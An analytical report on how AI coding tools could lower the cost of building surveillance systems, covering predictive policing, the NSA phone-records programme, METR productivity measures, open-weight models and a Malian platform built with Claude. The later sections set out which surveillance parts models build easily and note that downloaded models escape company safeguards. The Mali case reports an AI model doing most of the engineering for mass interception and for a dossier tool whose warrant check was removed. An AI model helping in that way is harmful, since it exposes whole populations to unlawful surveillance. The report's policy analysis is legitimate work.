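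The software failed partly because it made about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in one day, so even a perfect forecaster would have been wrong most of the time. The reporters could also count only crimes that somebody reported. The same product did better in a Los Angeles trial, where crime was almost twice as likely in the places it chose as in those chosen by police analysts, but its developers co-wrote that study.

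### How much of this was a coding problem

The scoring took very little programming. LASER calculated its scores by addition, and the first Chicago model used two counts and a curve. New York Times reporters came close to reproducing a later Chicago model with linear regression, a method taught in introductory statistics courses, although the city had not released the algorithm or all of its inputs. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), a team of four, used data from the police department to build their own model of who in Chicago was at high risk of gun violence. Its purpose was to refer men to a social programme instead of to the police.

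Connecting the records was harder than writing a score. Chicago upgraded its computer systems to extract arrest data automatically. Analysts in Los Angeles used Palantir's platform to see criminal histories, arrests and interview cards in one place. The department's Palantir applications cost about $1.8 million a year, though it used them for much more than LASER. The LASER programme cost $899,551 over eight years, including $413,142 for the research firm. A department that cannot afford Palantir could save far more by using AI to join its databases than by using it to write a score.

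Lack of access to the algorithm seems to have held back Chicago's police. An analyst with today's coding models could probably have rebuilt the score from the department's own data, as the reporters nearly did without them, and so avoided the delay in the handover. The department would still have needed money for staff to maintain the system, cleaner data, and something useful for district commanders to do with the names.

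The power to connect a score with a person was the scarcer input. The institute's researchers worked on data with the names removed, and the police then matched the scores to individuals. The reporters had nearly 400,000 rows and a good estimate of the formula, but they could not have identified anyone from the score alone, and they had no officers to act on the scores.

Identity records also limited whom the system could score. Chicago's police give a permanent number to everyone they arrest and fingerprint, but not to victims. This number largely solves entity resolution, the problem of working out which records refer to the same person. Someone arrested once for a minor offence could therefore have a score, while someone who had been shot but never arrested had none, even though the programme was meant to find people at risk of being shot.

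### What happened to people on the lists

In the summer of 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, who was 22, and warned him that he could end up dead like his best friend. McDaniel had several arrests but only one minor conviction, according to Knight Science Journalism. Attackers later shot him twice. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which draws on Matt Stroud's reporting for The Verge, blames Chicago's list of high-risk people and the resulting visit for making him a target. His case alone can't prove this, because he lived in a dangerous neighbourhood and had already lost a friend.

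The model correctly gave Shaquon Thomas a high risk score, above 500, but this did not prevent his death in a shooting in May 2015, at age 19, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot* reports.

Police can act on a score whether or not it is accurate. Chicago police used scores to plan large roundups and choose people for warning visits, and in 2015 they began including scores in arrest reports. Under police rules, anyone who had received a visit could face harsher charges at their next arrest. The score counted arrests that had ended without charges or in acquittal, so a person could face tougher treatment partly because of a crime they had not committed. Saunders and colleagues note that false positives matter little when the response is inexpensive and benign, such as an offer of help, but matter a great deal when it is invasive.

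Even a simple list can lead to many police visits. The Markup (2021) cites a newspaper investigation of another police list, which deputies used to check on people more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten of the people listed were minors, and many of the young people had only one or two earlier arrests.

LASER seems to have affected people less. Almost 30% of those in its database had no recorded follow-up, and officers who went looking for someone failed to find them about 70% of the time. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General could connect only one complaint and one lower-level use of force to the list. The single complaint is some reassurance, but half of the areas the office visited did not tell people they were listed, and people rarely complain about a list they don't know about. For about half of the recorded police activity, the inspectors also could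 not tell whether it was related to LASER. One area's bulletins told officers to stop the person pictured, although the city attorney had approved wording that said a listing was not grounds for a stop.

Newer programmes lead more directly from a flagged pattern to a police stop. Laperruque (2026) writes in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that US Border Patrol uses AI to search number-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags the cars for officers to pull over. He also describes a woman whom an officer stopped during a road trip across several states in September 2025 because her driving pattern had been flagged. A September 2026 account on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page describes Border Patrol units that also analyse people's financial activity and pass the results to local police. These accounts come from journalists and campaigners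 and don't include a hit rate like Plainfield's.

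## The United States phone-records programme

The National Security Agency (NSA) had its own engineers, whereas Chicago's police relied on an outside institute for their scores and Los Angeles paid a vendor to connect its databases. For more than a decade, the NSA also received phone records, which came to cover most Americans' calls. Its results are therefore a good guide to what mapping people's ties yields when the builder has both skill and data. Much of the public detail comes from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan US agency whose members saw classified files and a demonstration of the system.

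### How the NSA got the records

The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001, on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 the government moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that usually hears only the government's side, then issued orders lasting about 90 days each. These orders required certain phone companies to send the NSA all their new call records every day. The public learned of this in June 2013, when The Guardian reported on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

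Each record gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but no names and nothing the callers said. The government could still find a name through a reverse directory or a subpoena. The companies removed the data showing which mast a mobile phone had used. NSA technicians converted the records to a standard format and removed "high volume" numbers. The agency had to delete records after five years unless they had come up in a search.

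Three of the board's five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The law lets only the FBI obtain records, and nearly all of these records concerned people nobody suspected of anything. The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading was reasonable, and Cook counted at least 15 judges who had accepted it. Either way, the NSA had the data because the government could compel phone companies to hand it over.

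### From one number to 421,875

Analysts could query the database only after one of 22 designated officials had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a phone number was associated with a terrorist group named in the court's orders. The software then followed contacts outward from that number, called the "seed", for up to three hops. According to the NSA, the programme did not search for suspicious patterns, so it was what Strandburg calls targeted link analysis.

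If every number has *d* contacts and no two numbers share any, the number of phones at hop *h* is *d* to the power *h*:

| Hop | 75 contacts each | 40 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 40 |
| 2 | 5,625 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 421,875 | 64,000 |

The board worked the same example with 75 contacts and reported "over 420,000" numbers at the third hop, which agrees with the table. The analyst would get the complete call records of the 5,625 numbers at the second hop, but would see only the calls that third-hop numbers had with those 5,625.

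Radaelli and colleagues found that in real networks, tight-knit groups lower the number of people reached, and people with very many contacts raise it. The second effect can be large. The Stanford team's estimate of roughly 25,000 people within two hops of one phone is more than four times the model's figure for 75 contacts.

The government later cut the limit from three hops to two so that a search would catch fewer people. If each person has 75 contacts, that divides the reach of a search by 75. Patrick Mutchler, one of the Stanford researchers, told Stanford News (2016) that searching a shorter period of calls would reduce the reach further. In the model, a period short enough to halve everyone's contacts cuts a two-hop search to a quarter of its size and a three-hop search to an eighth.

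### The store of results

In 2012 the court approved an automated version, which traced every approved seed out to three hops at regular intervals and stored all the results in a repository called the "corporate store". The NSA used about 300 seeds that year. At 421,875 numbers per seed, that gives about 126.6 million numbers, and the board estimated over 120 million. Both figures count numbers shared between the seeds' networks more than once. The overlap must have been considerable at that size, so the true total was probably well below either figure.

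The rules for this store were much looser. An analyst with a valid foreign intelligence purpose could look up any number in it, including an American's, without any grounds for suspicion. Analysts could also use methods other than contact chaining. The court's orders set no limit on how long the NSA could keep the results and did not require a log of who searched them. The strict test therefore applied only to about 300 seeds a year, and analysts did not have to meet it to search the store, which may have covered a large part of the population.

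Contact chaining is easy to program, since the software only has to repeat one lookup. The NSA had more trouble with the code meant to enforce the rules. The government had assured the court that software would stop analysts from viewing the records of unapproved numbers, but in 2009 the court found that the agency's systems had been "never adequately designed to comply" with its restrictions. The board found no significant deliberate misuse and attributed the violations to the programme's size and complexity. An abusive version of this system would take less engineering than a lawful one, because a government that has no court to satisfy can leave out the access controls.

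### Twelve success stories

After Snowden's disclosures, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance programmes had contributed. The board examined the twelve that involved Section 215 to see whether investigators could have got the same result in each case by requesting particular people's records. A study of AI uplift needs this kind of baseline, which a list of successes doesn't provide.

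In five of the twelve cases, the phone records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no link to the United States. In seven, they added or confirmed details about suspects or plots investigators already knew about, nearly always duplicating what the FBI had found by other means. The records arguably helped identify one unknown suspect. The board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped discover or stop a plot, and found no threat to the United States where they had made "a concrete difference" to an investigation.

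One of the twelve was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, a case in which DHS officials also gave credit to fusion centres. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting emails between Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records later provided a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

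The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a Somali number it was tracking for its association with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin before and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 he and three other men were convicted of funding the group. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) puts the donation at $8,500. The board doubted that finding Moalin had required everyone's records, because the NSA already had the Somali number and could have started from that.

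Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers, or fewer than three numbers a day. Nearly all the records it collected went unread.

### The agency's defence

The NSA justified the programme partly by its speed. A subpoena could take days and had to go to each phone company separately, while the agency could get results from its own database almost at once. The database also held five years of records, whereas companies had to keep theirs for only 18 months.

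The agency's best argument was breadth, meaning that the programme automatically returned the contacts of a suspect's contacts. Suppose a suspect, A, calls an unknown person, B, and nothing about the calls looks unusual. An investigator with limited time might never request B's records, and so never learn that B also calls C, another suspect. If B's contacts arrive automatically, the investigator can see the link between A and C immediately. The board accepted that such links could matter, but had seen little evidence that speed, history or breadth had produced a result the government could not have got otherwise. The alternatives were also better than the agency's comparison suggested. At least one phone company could supply the contacts of a target's contacts on request, and until 2008 phone company employees had worked inside an FBI office, searching call records for agents.

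Officials also argued that the programme might have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man named Khalid, later one of the hijackers. It did not know that he was calling from San Diego, but it had the safe house's number and could have asked US phone companies who had called it. The CIA also knew that he had a US visa and did not tell the FBI. The board's answer is convincing here, because the safe house's number would have been enough to trace him.

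The argument that the programme is like fire insurance, worth having even if there has been no fire, is harder to answer. Brand thought its main benefit was that the records would be available immediately in a crisis. Large attacks are rare, and seven years without a clear success do not prove that there would be none in the eighth. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot or of the failed attacks on an airliner and Times Square. It also thought that collecting nearly everyone's call records required strong evidence of benefit, and a majority recommended closing the programme. Brand and Cook disagreed, but all five members wanted to cut searches to two hops and keep records for three years instead of five.

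### The successor programme

The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended bulk collection. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could get those within two hops of a target that the court had approved. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed this version in 2020, it found that the volume was still large:

| Year | Call records received |
|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 151 million |
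| 2017 | 534 million |
| 2018 | 434 million |

These totals include duplicates and numbers that businesses used for marketing, so they overstate how many separate calls the agency learned about. The count of phone numbers is a better measure of how many people were affected. POGO's *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance* cites an official figure of 19,372,544 numbers from late May 2018 to the end of that year, although the government added only 11 new targets in 2018. If each number had 75 contacts, 11 targets would lead to about 62,700 numbers within two hops, but the official figure is about 300 times higher. Orders carried over from earlier targets may explain part of the gap, and a single business line with thousands of callers could explain much more.

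The programme cost over $100 million in three years, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports that drew on the records, and only two gave the FBI new information (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). After one of those two, the FBI checked a person and took no further action. The other provided new information about a known phone number and led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The programme therefore cost more than $6 million per report, and about $50 million for each one with new information.

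The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of compliance problems. Some of the data it received was faulty, and the errors kept recurring despite the agency's considerable efforts to fix them. Phone companies make these records for billing, and the board noted that using them for intelligence was complex. This was a maintenance problem, and AI coding tools might have helped engineers find bad records sooner. However, cleaner data would not necessarily have given the FBI more new leads.

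### Looking for 100 people in a million

The NSA started its searches from suspects. A government that wants to find unknown plotters without a suspect to start from has to test everyone, and because plotters are rare, most of the people flagged by even a very accurate test will be innocent.

Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 belong to a secret group, and that a test flags 99% of members and clears 99% of everyone else.

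| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The test finds 99 of the 100 members but also flags 9,999 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in 102 is a member. If an officer needs one working day to check each name, the list would take one officer about 45 years.

A better test would help, but it would have to clear 99.99% of innocent people for half of those flagged to be members. Running a second 99% test on everyone flagged by the first would have the same effect if the two tests made unrelated mistakes, but they probably would not. Strandburg points out that a covert cell may look like a lawful but unpopular group, so if the first test mistakes such a group for a cell, the second is likely to do the same. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* also argues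 that performance limits inherent in machine learning reduce how much mass surveillance adds to security.

Ball, who reported on the Snowden documents for The Guardian, argues that the NSA collected more data than it could analyse, and that AI has removed this limit. He is probably right that models can read far more than analysts could. For instance, they could work through the 10,098 names much faster if they had other records to check them against. But the board found that the phone records mostly repeated what the FBI already knew, and faster reading would not have changed that. Ball's argument is stronger for identifying protesters, the use that worries him most.

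### Three academics and 800 phones

In the same years, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell at Stanford inferred intimate facts about volunteers from the same kind of data, in phone logs the volunteers had shared. They checked some of these inferences against information from Facebook.

Besides the heart patient's condition, the team could infer from call records a relapse of multiple sclerosis, an abortion, an attempt to buy an automatic rifle and a plan to start growing marijuana (MindBlog, 2016). The researchers, quoted by Boing Boing, described their machine-learning methods as effective but "relatively rudimentary". They thought subscriber records and mobile phone locations would allow better tests.

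The results show that sensitive inferences are possible, but not how often they would be right across a whole country. A person who calls a clinic, for example, may be a patient, a patient's daughter or a supplier. A striking correct inference is also easier to notice than a wrong one.

The study still helps to explain what the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board called a paradox. The board had concluded that phone records can reveal a great deal about an innocent person's life, yet had not proved useful for identifying unknown terrorists. Much of the difference comes from whether an analyst can tell whose number was called. A cardiology clinic, a gun shop and an abortion provider all publish their phone numbers, so a call to one of them is revealing once the analyst looks up the number. Analysts have to learn a terrorist cell's number from an informant or an intercepted message,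 and by then they have often already found the suspect.

### Rare plotters and known opponents

Political parties, unions and protest groups are more like the clinic than the cell, because they publish their phone numbers so that supporters can call. A hostile government can use those numbers as seeds. One hop from a party's office finds many of its members, donors and suppliers, and a second hop shows which of them also talk to each other. The National Rifle Association, which lobbies for gun owners, argued in court that the NSA's programme amounted to forcing it to disclose its membership list, because the agency received the records of everyone who phoned the association. The board saw no evidence that the NSA had used the records this way. Some groups still said the programme had affected them. One that campaigns for medical privacy told a court that it got far fewer calls from whistleblowers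 after the programme became public.

False positives are also less of a problem for this task. If 100,000 of the million people support the opposition, the same 99% test correctly flags 99,000 supporters and wrongly flags 9,000 other people. About 92% of the flagged people are then supporters, compared with 1% in the search for the secret group. A government that only wants to frighten people may not mind wrongly flagging the other 8%. The NSA's poor results against terrorism therefore give little reason to think that a government would fail to identify its critics this way.

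The NSA had far more engineers and data than the Stanford team, yet it got less from phone records for its purpose than the academics got for theirs. Both groups could program well enough, but the NSA's task was harder. The academics lacked access to phone companies' records, which limited their study to a few hundred volunteers. If they had worked for a ministry that could order the companies to hand over everyone's records, a team of about that size could probably have mapped a known opposition in 2016 without AI. Running the system for a whole country would have needed more engineers and computers.

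Everyone involved in both cases could program. The Stanford team's methods were simple by the standards of its field, but most officials could not have used them. AI code generation could therefore matter most to a ministry that has the records but no such team, as the national platform that one consultant built in Mali suggests. The NSA would have gained much less, because better code could not have identified which of its millions of numbers belonged to a terrorist.

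## How much AI helps people write software

For people who can already program, such as the NSA's engineers, AI should mainly save time. In an early attempt to measure this, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, according to METR (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran the randomised trial from February to June 2025. Each developer listed tasks they already meant to do on their own projects, METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

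These developers knew their projects well, which may explain part of the result. Telling a model what to change and checking its code can take longer than making the change yourself.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up (k) |
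|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The last column shows each estimate converted to k, the speed-up factor in the effort formula. If engineering is half of a project, a k of 1.22 cuts the total effort by only 9%.

METR considers the two later estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, although METR had also cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. For such a task k is 10, so the trial was losing the tasks on which AI helped most. Some developers also ran several AI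 agents at once while doing other work, and could not easily say how long each task had taken.

TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) looked for variation among the remaining tasks, but could not recover the missing ones. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

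Later estimates are higher but depend on more assumptions. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him. More code is weak evidence of more finished work, since models can write more code than a task needs.

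METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate measures model progress, which also depends on ideas and computing power, so it cannot be used as an estimate of k.

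### What models can do without help

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, measures what AI models can do without a human developer. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Models then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is likely to complete half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that the model needs to run for 27 hours.

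METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the model's horizon is h, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of 6.75 hours or less. People who need dependable results therefore have to give models much shorter tasks than the headline figure suggests.

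In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost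 equally hard for models. A model that can write a script that would take a person three minutes can therefore often write one that would take half an hour, but going from half an hour to five hours is a much bigger step.

The tasks are also more clearly defined than most work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each one is self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. It compares the models with a new hire or a freelancer, because the people METR timed had never seen the project before. Somebody building a surveillance system from nothing is in a similar position, so the time horizon may be a better guide for them than the 2025 trial, whose developers were changing software they already knew. But in the second trial, the 47 new developers, some of whom had smaller and newer projects, gained less than the returning ones.

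Models do worse on work that can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models against automatic checks.

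### What happens at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when its researchers gave the company's own agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000.

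OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post from September with the same main title, explains the method. A model reads records of the work and judges whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out cases where the outcome is uncertain. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once.

The September post also reports that attendance fell in 2026 at sessions where several OpenAI teams helped researchers with the company's systems, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in a main technical support channel fell too. Researchers were apparently asking AI for some of the help they would once have sought from specialists. A lone engineer would need this kind of help to do the work of a team. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities and judged the results.

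Models may be able to complete much longer tasks in METR's tests than in office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. One of his comparisons implies that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because researchers give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, whereas METR chooses tasks that have a solution. Naam is still right that a builder with a vague request and messy data should not expect models to do as well as they do on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

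METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. Someone building a private tool has no colleagues to satisfy and may use code that reviewers on a careful project would reject. That code would be hard to follow, and so harder to change later.

### People who cannot program

There is little evidence on how much AI helps novices write software. METR's trials recruited experienced developers, and OpenAI studied its own research staff. Neither followed non-programmers as they tried to turn an idea into a working system, so the results don't show how often novices succeed, how many security flaws their software has, or whether it still works six months later.

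METR's time horizon comes closest, because the model does the tasks without human help. Once a task is written out with a clear test of success, it makes little difference whether a programmer or a clerk gives it to the model. But METR's staff write those tasks, and a clerk would have to write their own. A police officer who asks for "a map of who knows whom" has not decided whether one call counts as a tie, how far back to look or what to do about shared phones. The officer can get suggestions or clarifying questions from a model, but still has to recognise a bad answer.

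Recognising failure also determines how much a person gains from trying again. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on that mixed third:

| How the person uses the model | Tasks finished correctly |
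|---|---|
| Accepts the first attempt | 50% |
| Spots a failure and tries once more | 58% |
| Spots every failure and keeps trying | 67% |

Someone who can't tell a good result from a bad one stays at a 50% success rate and believes all of the tasks are finished. Patience and good tests can raise that to 67%. Going higher requires splitting up the task or finding out what the model keeps getting wrong, which programmers do for a living. The tasks that newer models fail are harder than the ones GPT-5 failed, but a novice who gives them harder tasks will have the same trouble.

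Anyone can notice that a page won't load and ask the model to fix it, but other faults are easy to miss. Suppose a phone company stores numbers with a country code and a police database stores them without one. A program that matches the two sets of records without accounting for the difference will leave thousands of people off its map, and the map will still look complete. An experienced engineer would check for this by counting how many records matched.

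Security flaws are even easier to miss, because a database that anyone on the internet can open looks the same to its owner as a secure one. Even programmers miss such flaws, as the contractor on the DHS network did. Upkeep would also be a problem, because a surveillance system has to keep working when a phone company changes its file format, whereas METR's tasks end when the program passes its test. A novice can ask a model to fix the program, but first has to notice that the new records are wrong.

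Many people who can't program well know a great deal about the data. ErnestScribbler reports that AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis of METR's figures, while the author wrote the article and helped devise the analysis. This is one case, and the author clearly knew how to check a statistical result. A police analyst who has spent years with arrest records may similarly be able to see that a map is wrong without being able to read the code behind it. Such an analyst probably gains more from AI than a complete beginner or an experienced engineer, although these trials didn't test this.

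Stories about what beginners have built also call for caution. METR warns that even professional developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. A beginner who says a program works has usually seen it run, which is a much weaker test than checking its results against people whose connections are already known.

### Ordinary parts and unusual ones

Most of a relational surveillance system resembles software that businesses already use. For each part, the table lists the commercial counterpart and how easily a builder could find mistakes.

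| Part | Ordinary counterpart | How easy mistakes are to find |
|---|---|---|
| Importing records | Loading bank statements into accounts | Fairly easy: totals should agree |
| Database | Customer files | Easy: known entries should appear |
| Matching records to people | Removing duplicate customers | Hard: the true answer is often unknown |
| Graph of ties | Contact suggestions on a social network | Fairly easy on a small example |
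| Dashboard | Sales reports | Easy for layout, harder for the figures |
| Telecom interception | Almost none | Hard without a phone network |
| Live data from a whole country | Card payments | Hard until the system is under full load |

Importing, storing and displaying records are close to the work models do best. Programmers have published a lot of code for all three, and each breaks down into short tasks whose results a person can check. A builder can also check the network measures on five people, such as Ana and her contacts, before running them on five million.

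Businesses often match records, but wrongly merging two people's records does more harm in surveillance than in a shop's customer file, as in the example of Ana's prepaid phone. A model can easily write a matching program that runs, but if the records don't contain enough information, neither the model nor the builder can tell whether two of them belong to the same person. Chicago's police largely avoided this problem because they had fingerprints.

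Telecom interception software has few commercial counterparts. It has to work with equipment inside a phone company's network, and a builder can't test it without access to such a network. Models have probably seen much less of this code than code for shops and offices, and some of the knowledge stays within phone companies and their suppliers. A government that can demand call records may be able to map people's ties to each other without intercepting anything.

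Very large live flows are also difficult because so many records arrive each second. A country with 20 million phone users who each generate ten records a day produces 200 million records a day, or about 2,300 a second on average and more at busy times. A town of 50,000 at the same rate produces about six a second, which an ordinary database can handle. Faults in the national system may appear only when many machines are working at once, so a test on a laptop will not find them. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models, which also has to handle many requests quickly. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that models are less reliable at this kind of engineering than at building dashboards.

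Most relational surveillance doesn't need live data. Phone companies sent the NSA new records once a day, and contact chaining works on old calls as well as recent ones. An office with a copy of stored records could map the relationships in a town using only the ordinary parts in the table, which are also the parts a non-programmer is most likely to finish with AI.

### Models that anyone can download

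AI companies can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but not when someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. The smaller the gap in capability between the best open and closed models, the less a company's safeguards can prevent.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. It takes an open model's score on an index of general capability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as high.

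| Open-weight model | Gap when released | Gap on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (United States) | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi's gap behind closed models grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

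Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data on task length and estimated that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed models, which can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Raschka's three-month gap gives a similar ratio. With task horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model 93 days behind could handle tasks about 55% as long as the leading model could, or around 15 hours rather than 27. This assumes that the gap in general capability also holds for long software tasks, which is uncertain.

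The remaining gap between open and closed models may not matter for many surveillance tools. Mozilla judges that both kinds of model can do tasks that take under eight hours, and a builder can often divide work like importing records or making a dashboard into pieces shorter than that. If a company refused to let its closed model help, that would then mostly be an inconvenience. A refusal would matter more for a national system with live data, which may depend on the best model available.

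Running a leading open model privately takes powerful servers, which a small office would have to buy or rent. This is a real cost, but a security service could afford it. Safeguards added later would not affect a copy the service had already downloaded. Many builders will still choose a closed model because it is better and easier to use, as the consultant in Mali did, and the company that runs it has a chance to notice what they are making.

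## Mali: a national platform built by one consultant

Mali is the closest known case to one person using a coding model to build surveillance of a whole country. Anthropic traced the work to one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État (ANSE). The consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a platform meant to cover all three national mobile operators and their roughly 25 million SIM cards.

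Between January and July 2026, Anthropic shut down the surveillance operations described in its report, which it published on 10 September. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) points out that none of them needed the company's strongest models. They all ran on Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are less capable than the newer Fable and Mythos.

### What the platform collects and infers

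The bottom layer of Lakana 360 collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Unlike the NSA's phone-records programme, it collects the content of communications as well as metadata.

According to Anthropic, the platform also uses that data to recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards and to flag people who use encryption or a VPN (a virtual private network, which hides what a phone is doing online). It infers clandestine meetings, keeps watch lists tied to areas on a map, and matches people against the national biometric civil registry and other state registers. A language model can then write an intelligence dossier on any phone number.

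The platform infers who meets whom, so it is relational surveillance as well as mass surveillance. Anthropic doesn't mention contact chaining, but the call records would allow it.

The voice and registry features are both forms of entity resolution. They address the problem of identifying who was really using Ana's prepaid phone, but they can also make it worse by pointing to the wrong person. If the software wrongly matches one voice in 10,000, a search for one person across 25 million SIM cards would return about 2,500 false matches. At one error in a million, it would still return 25. Anthropic gives no error rates and may not know them.

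It is also unclear how much of the country the platform covers. Anthropic describes Lakana 360 in one place as "capable of surveilling" all three networks and in another as monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards. That is the total number of cards on the three networks, so it is the most the platform could reach. Anthropic could see what the consultant asked Claude to build, but it could not see the servers in Mali.

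Intercepting calls and handling a whole country's live data should be the two hardest jobs for coding models. The most likely explanation for how one consultant built the platform is that equipment inside the phone networks was already capturing the calls, since manufacturers commonly build in functions for court-ordered interception. The new software would then only have had to receive and sort what that equipment sent. Alternatively, models may be better at this work than their results elsewhere suggest, the consultant may already have known telecoms well, or the platform may work badly.

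### The warrant check

Malian law requires a court order before anyone discloses certain surveillance records. The component that writes dossiers originally required a warrant, but the consultant removed that requirement. Anthropic says this happened "at the operator's request", probably meaning whoever was running the project, not a phone company. The component became a "national pipeline" with the warrant check off by default and no limit on how long it keeps data.

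The NSA struggled for years to make its software enforce a court's rules, whereas in Mali somebody had already built a control and turning it off was a small change. "Off by default" suggests that the control still exists, so ANSE could turn it back on if a court or a later government insisted. But the control offers little protection if the intelligence service can switch it off whenever it likes.

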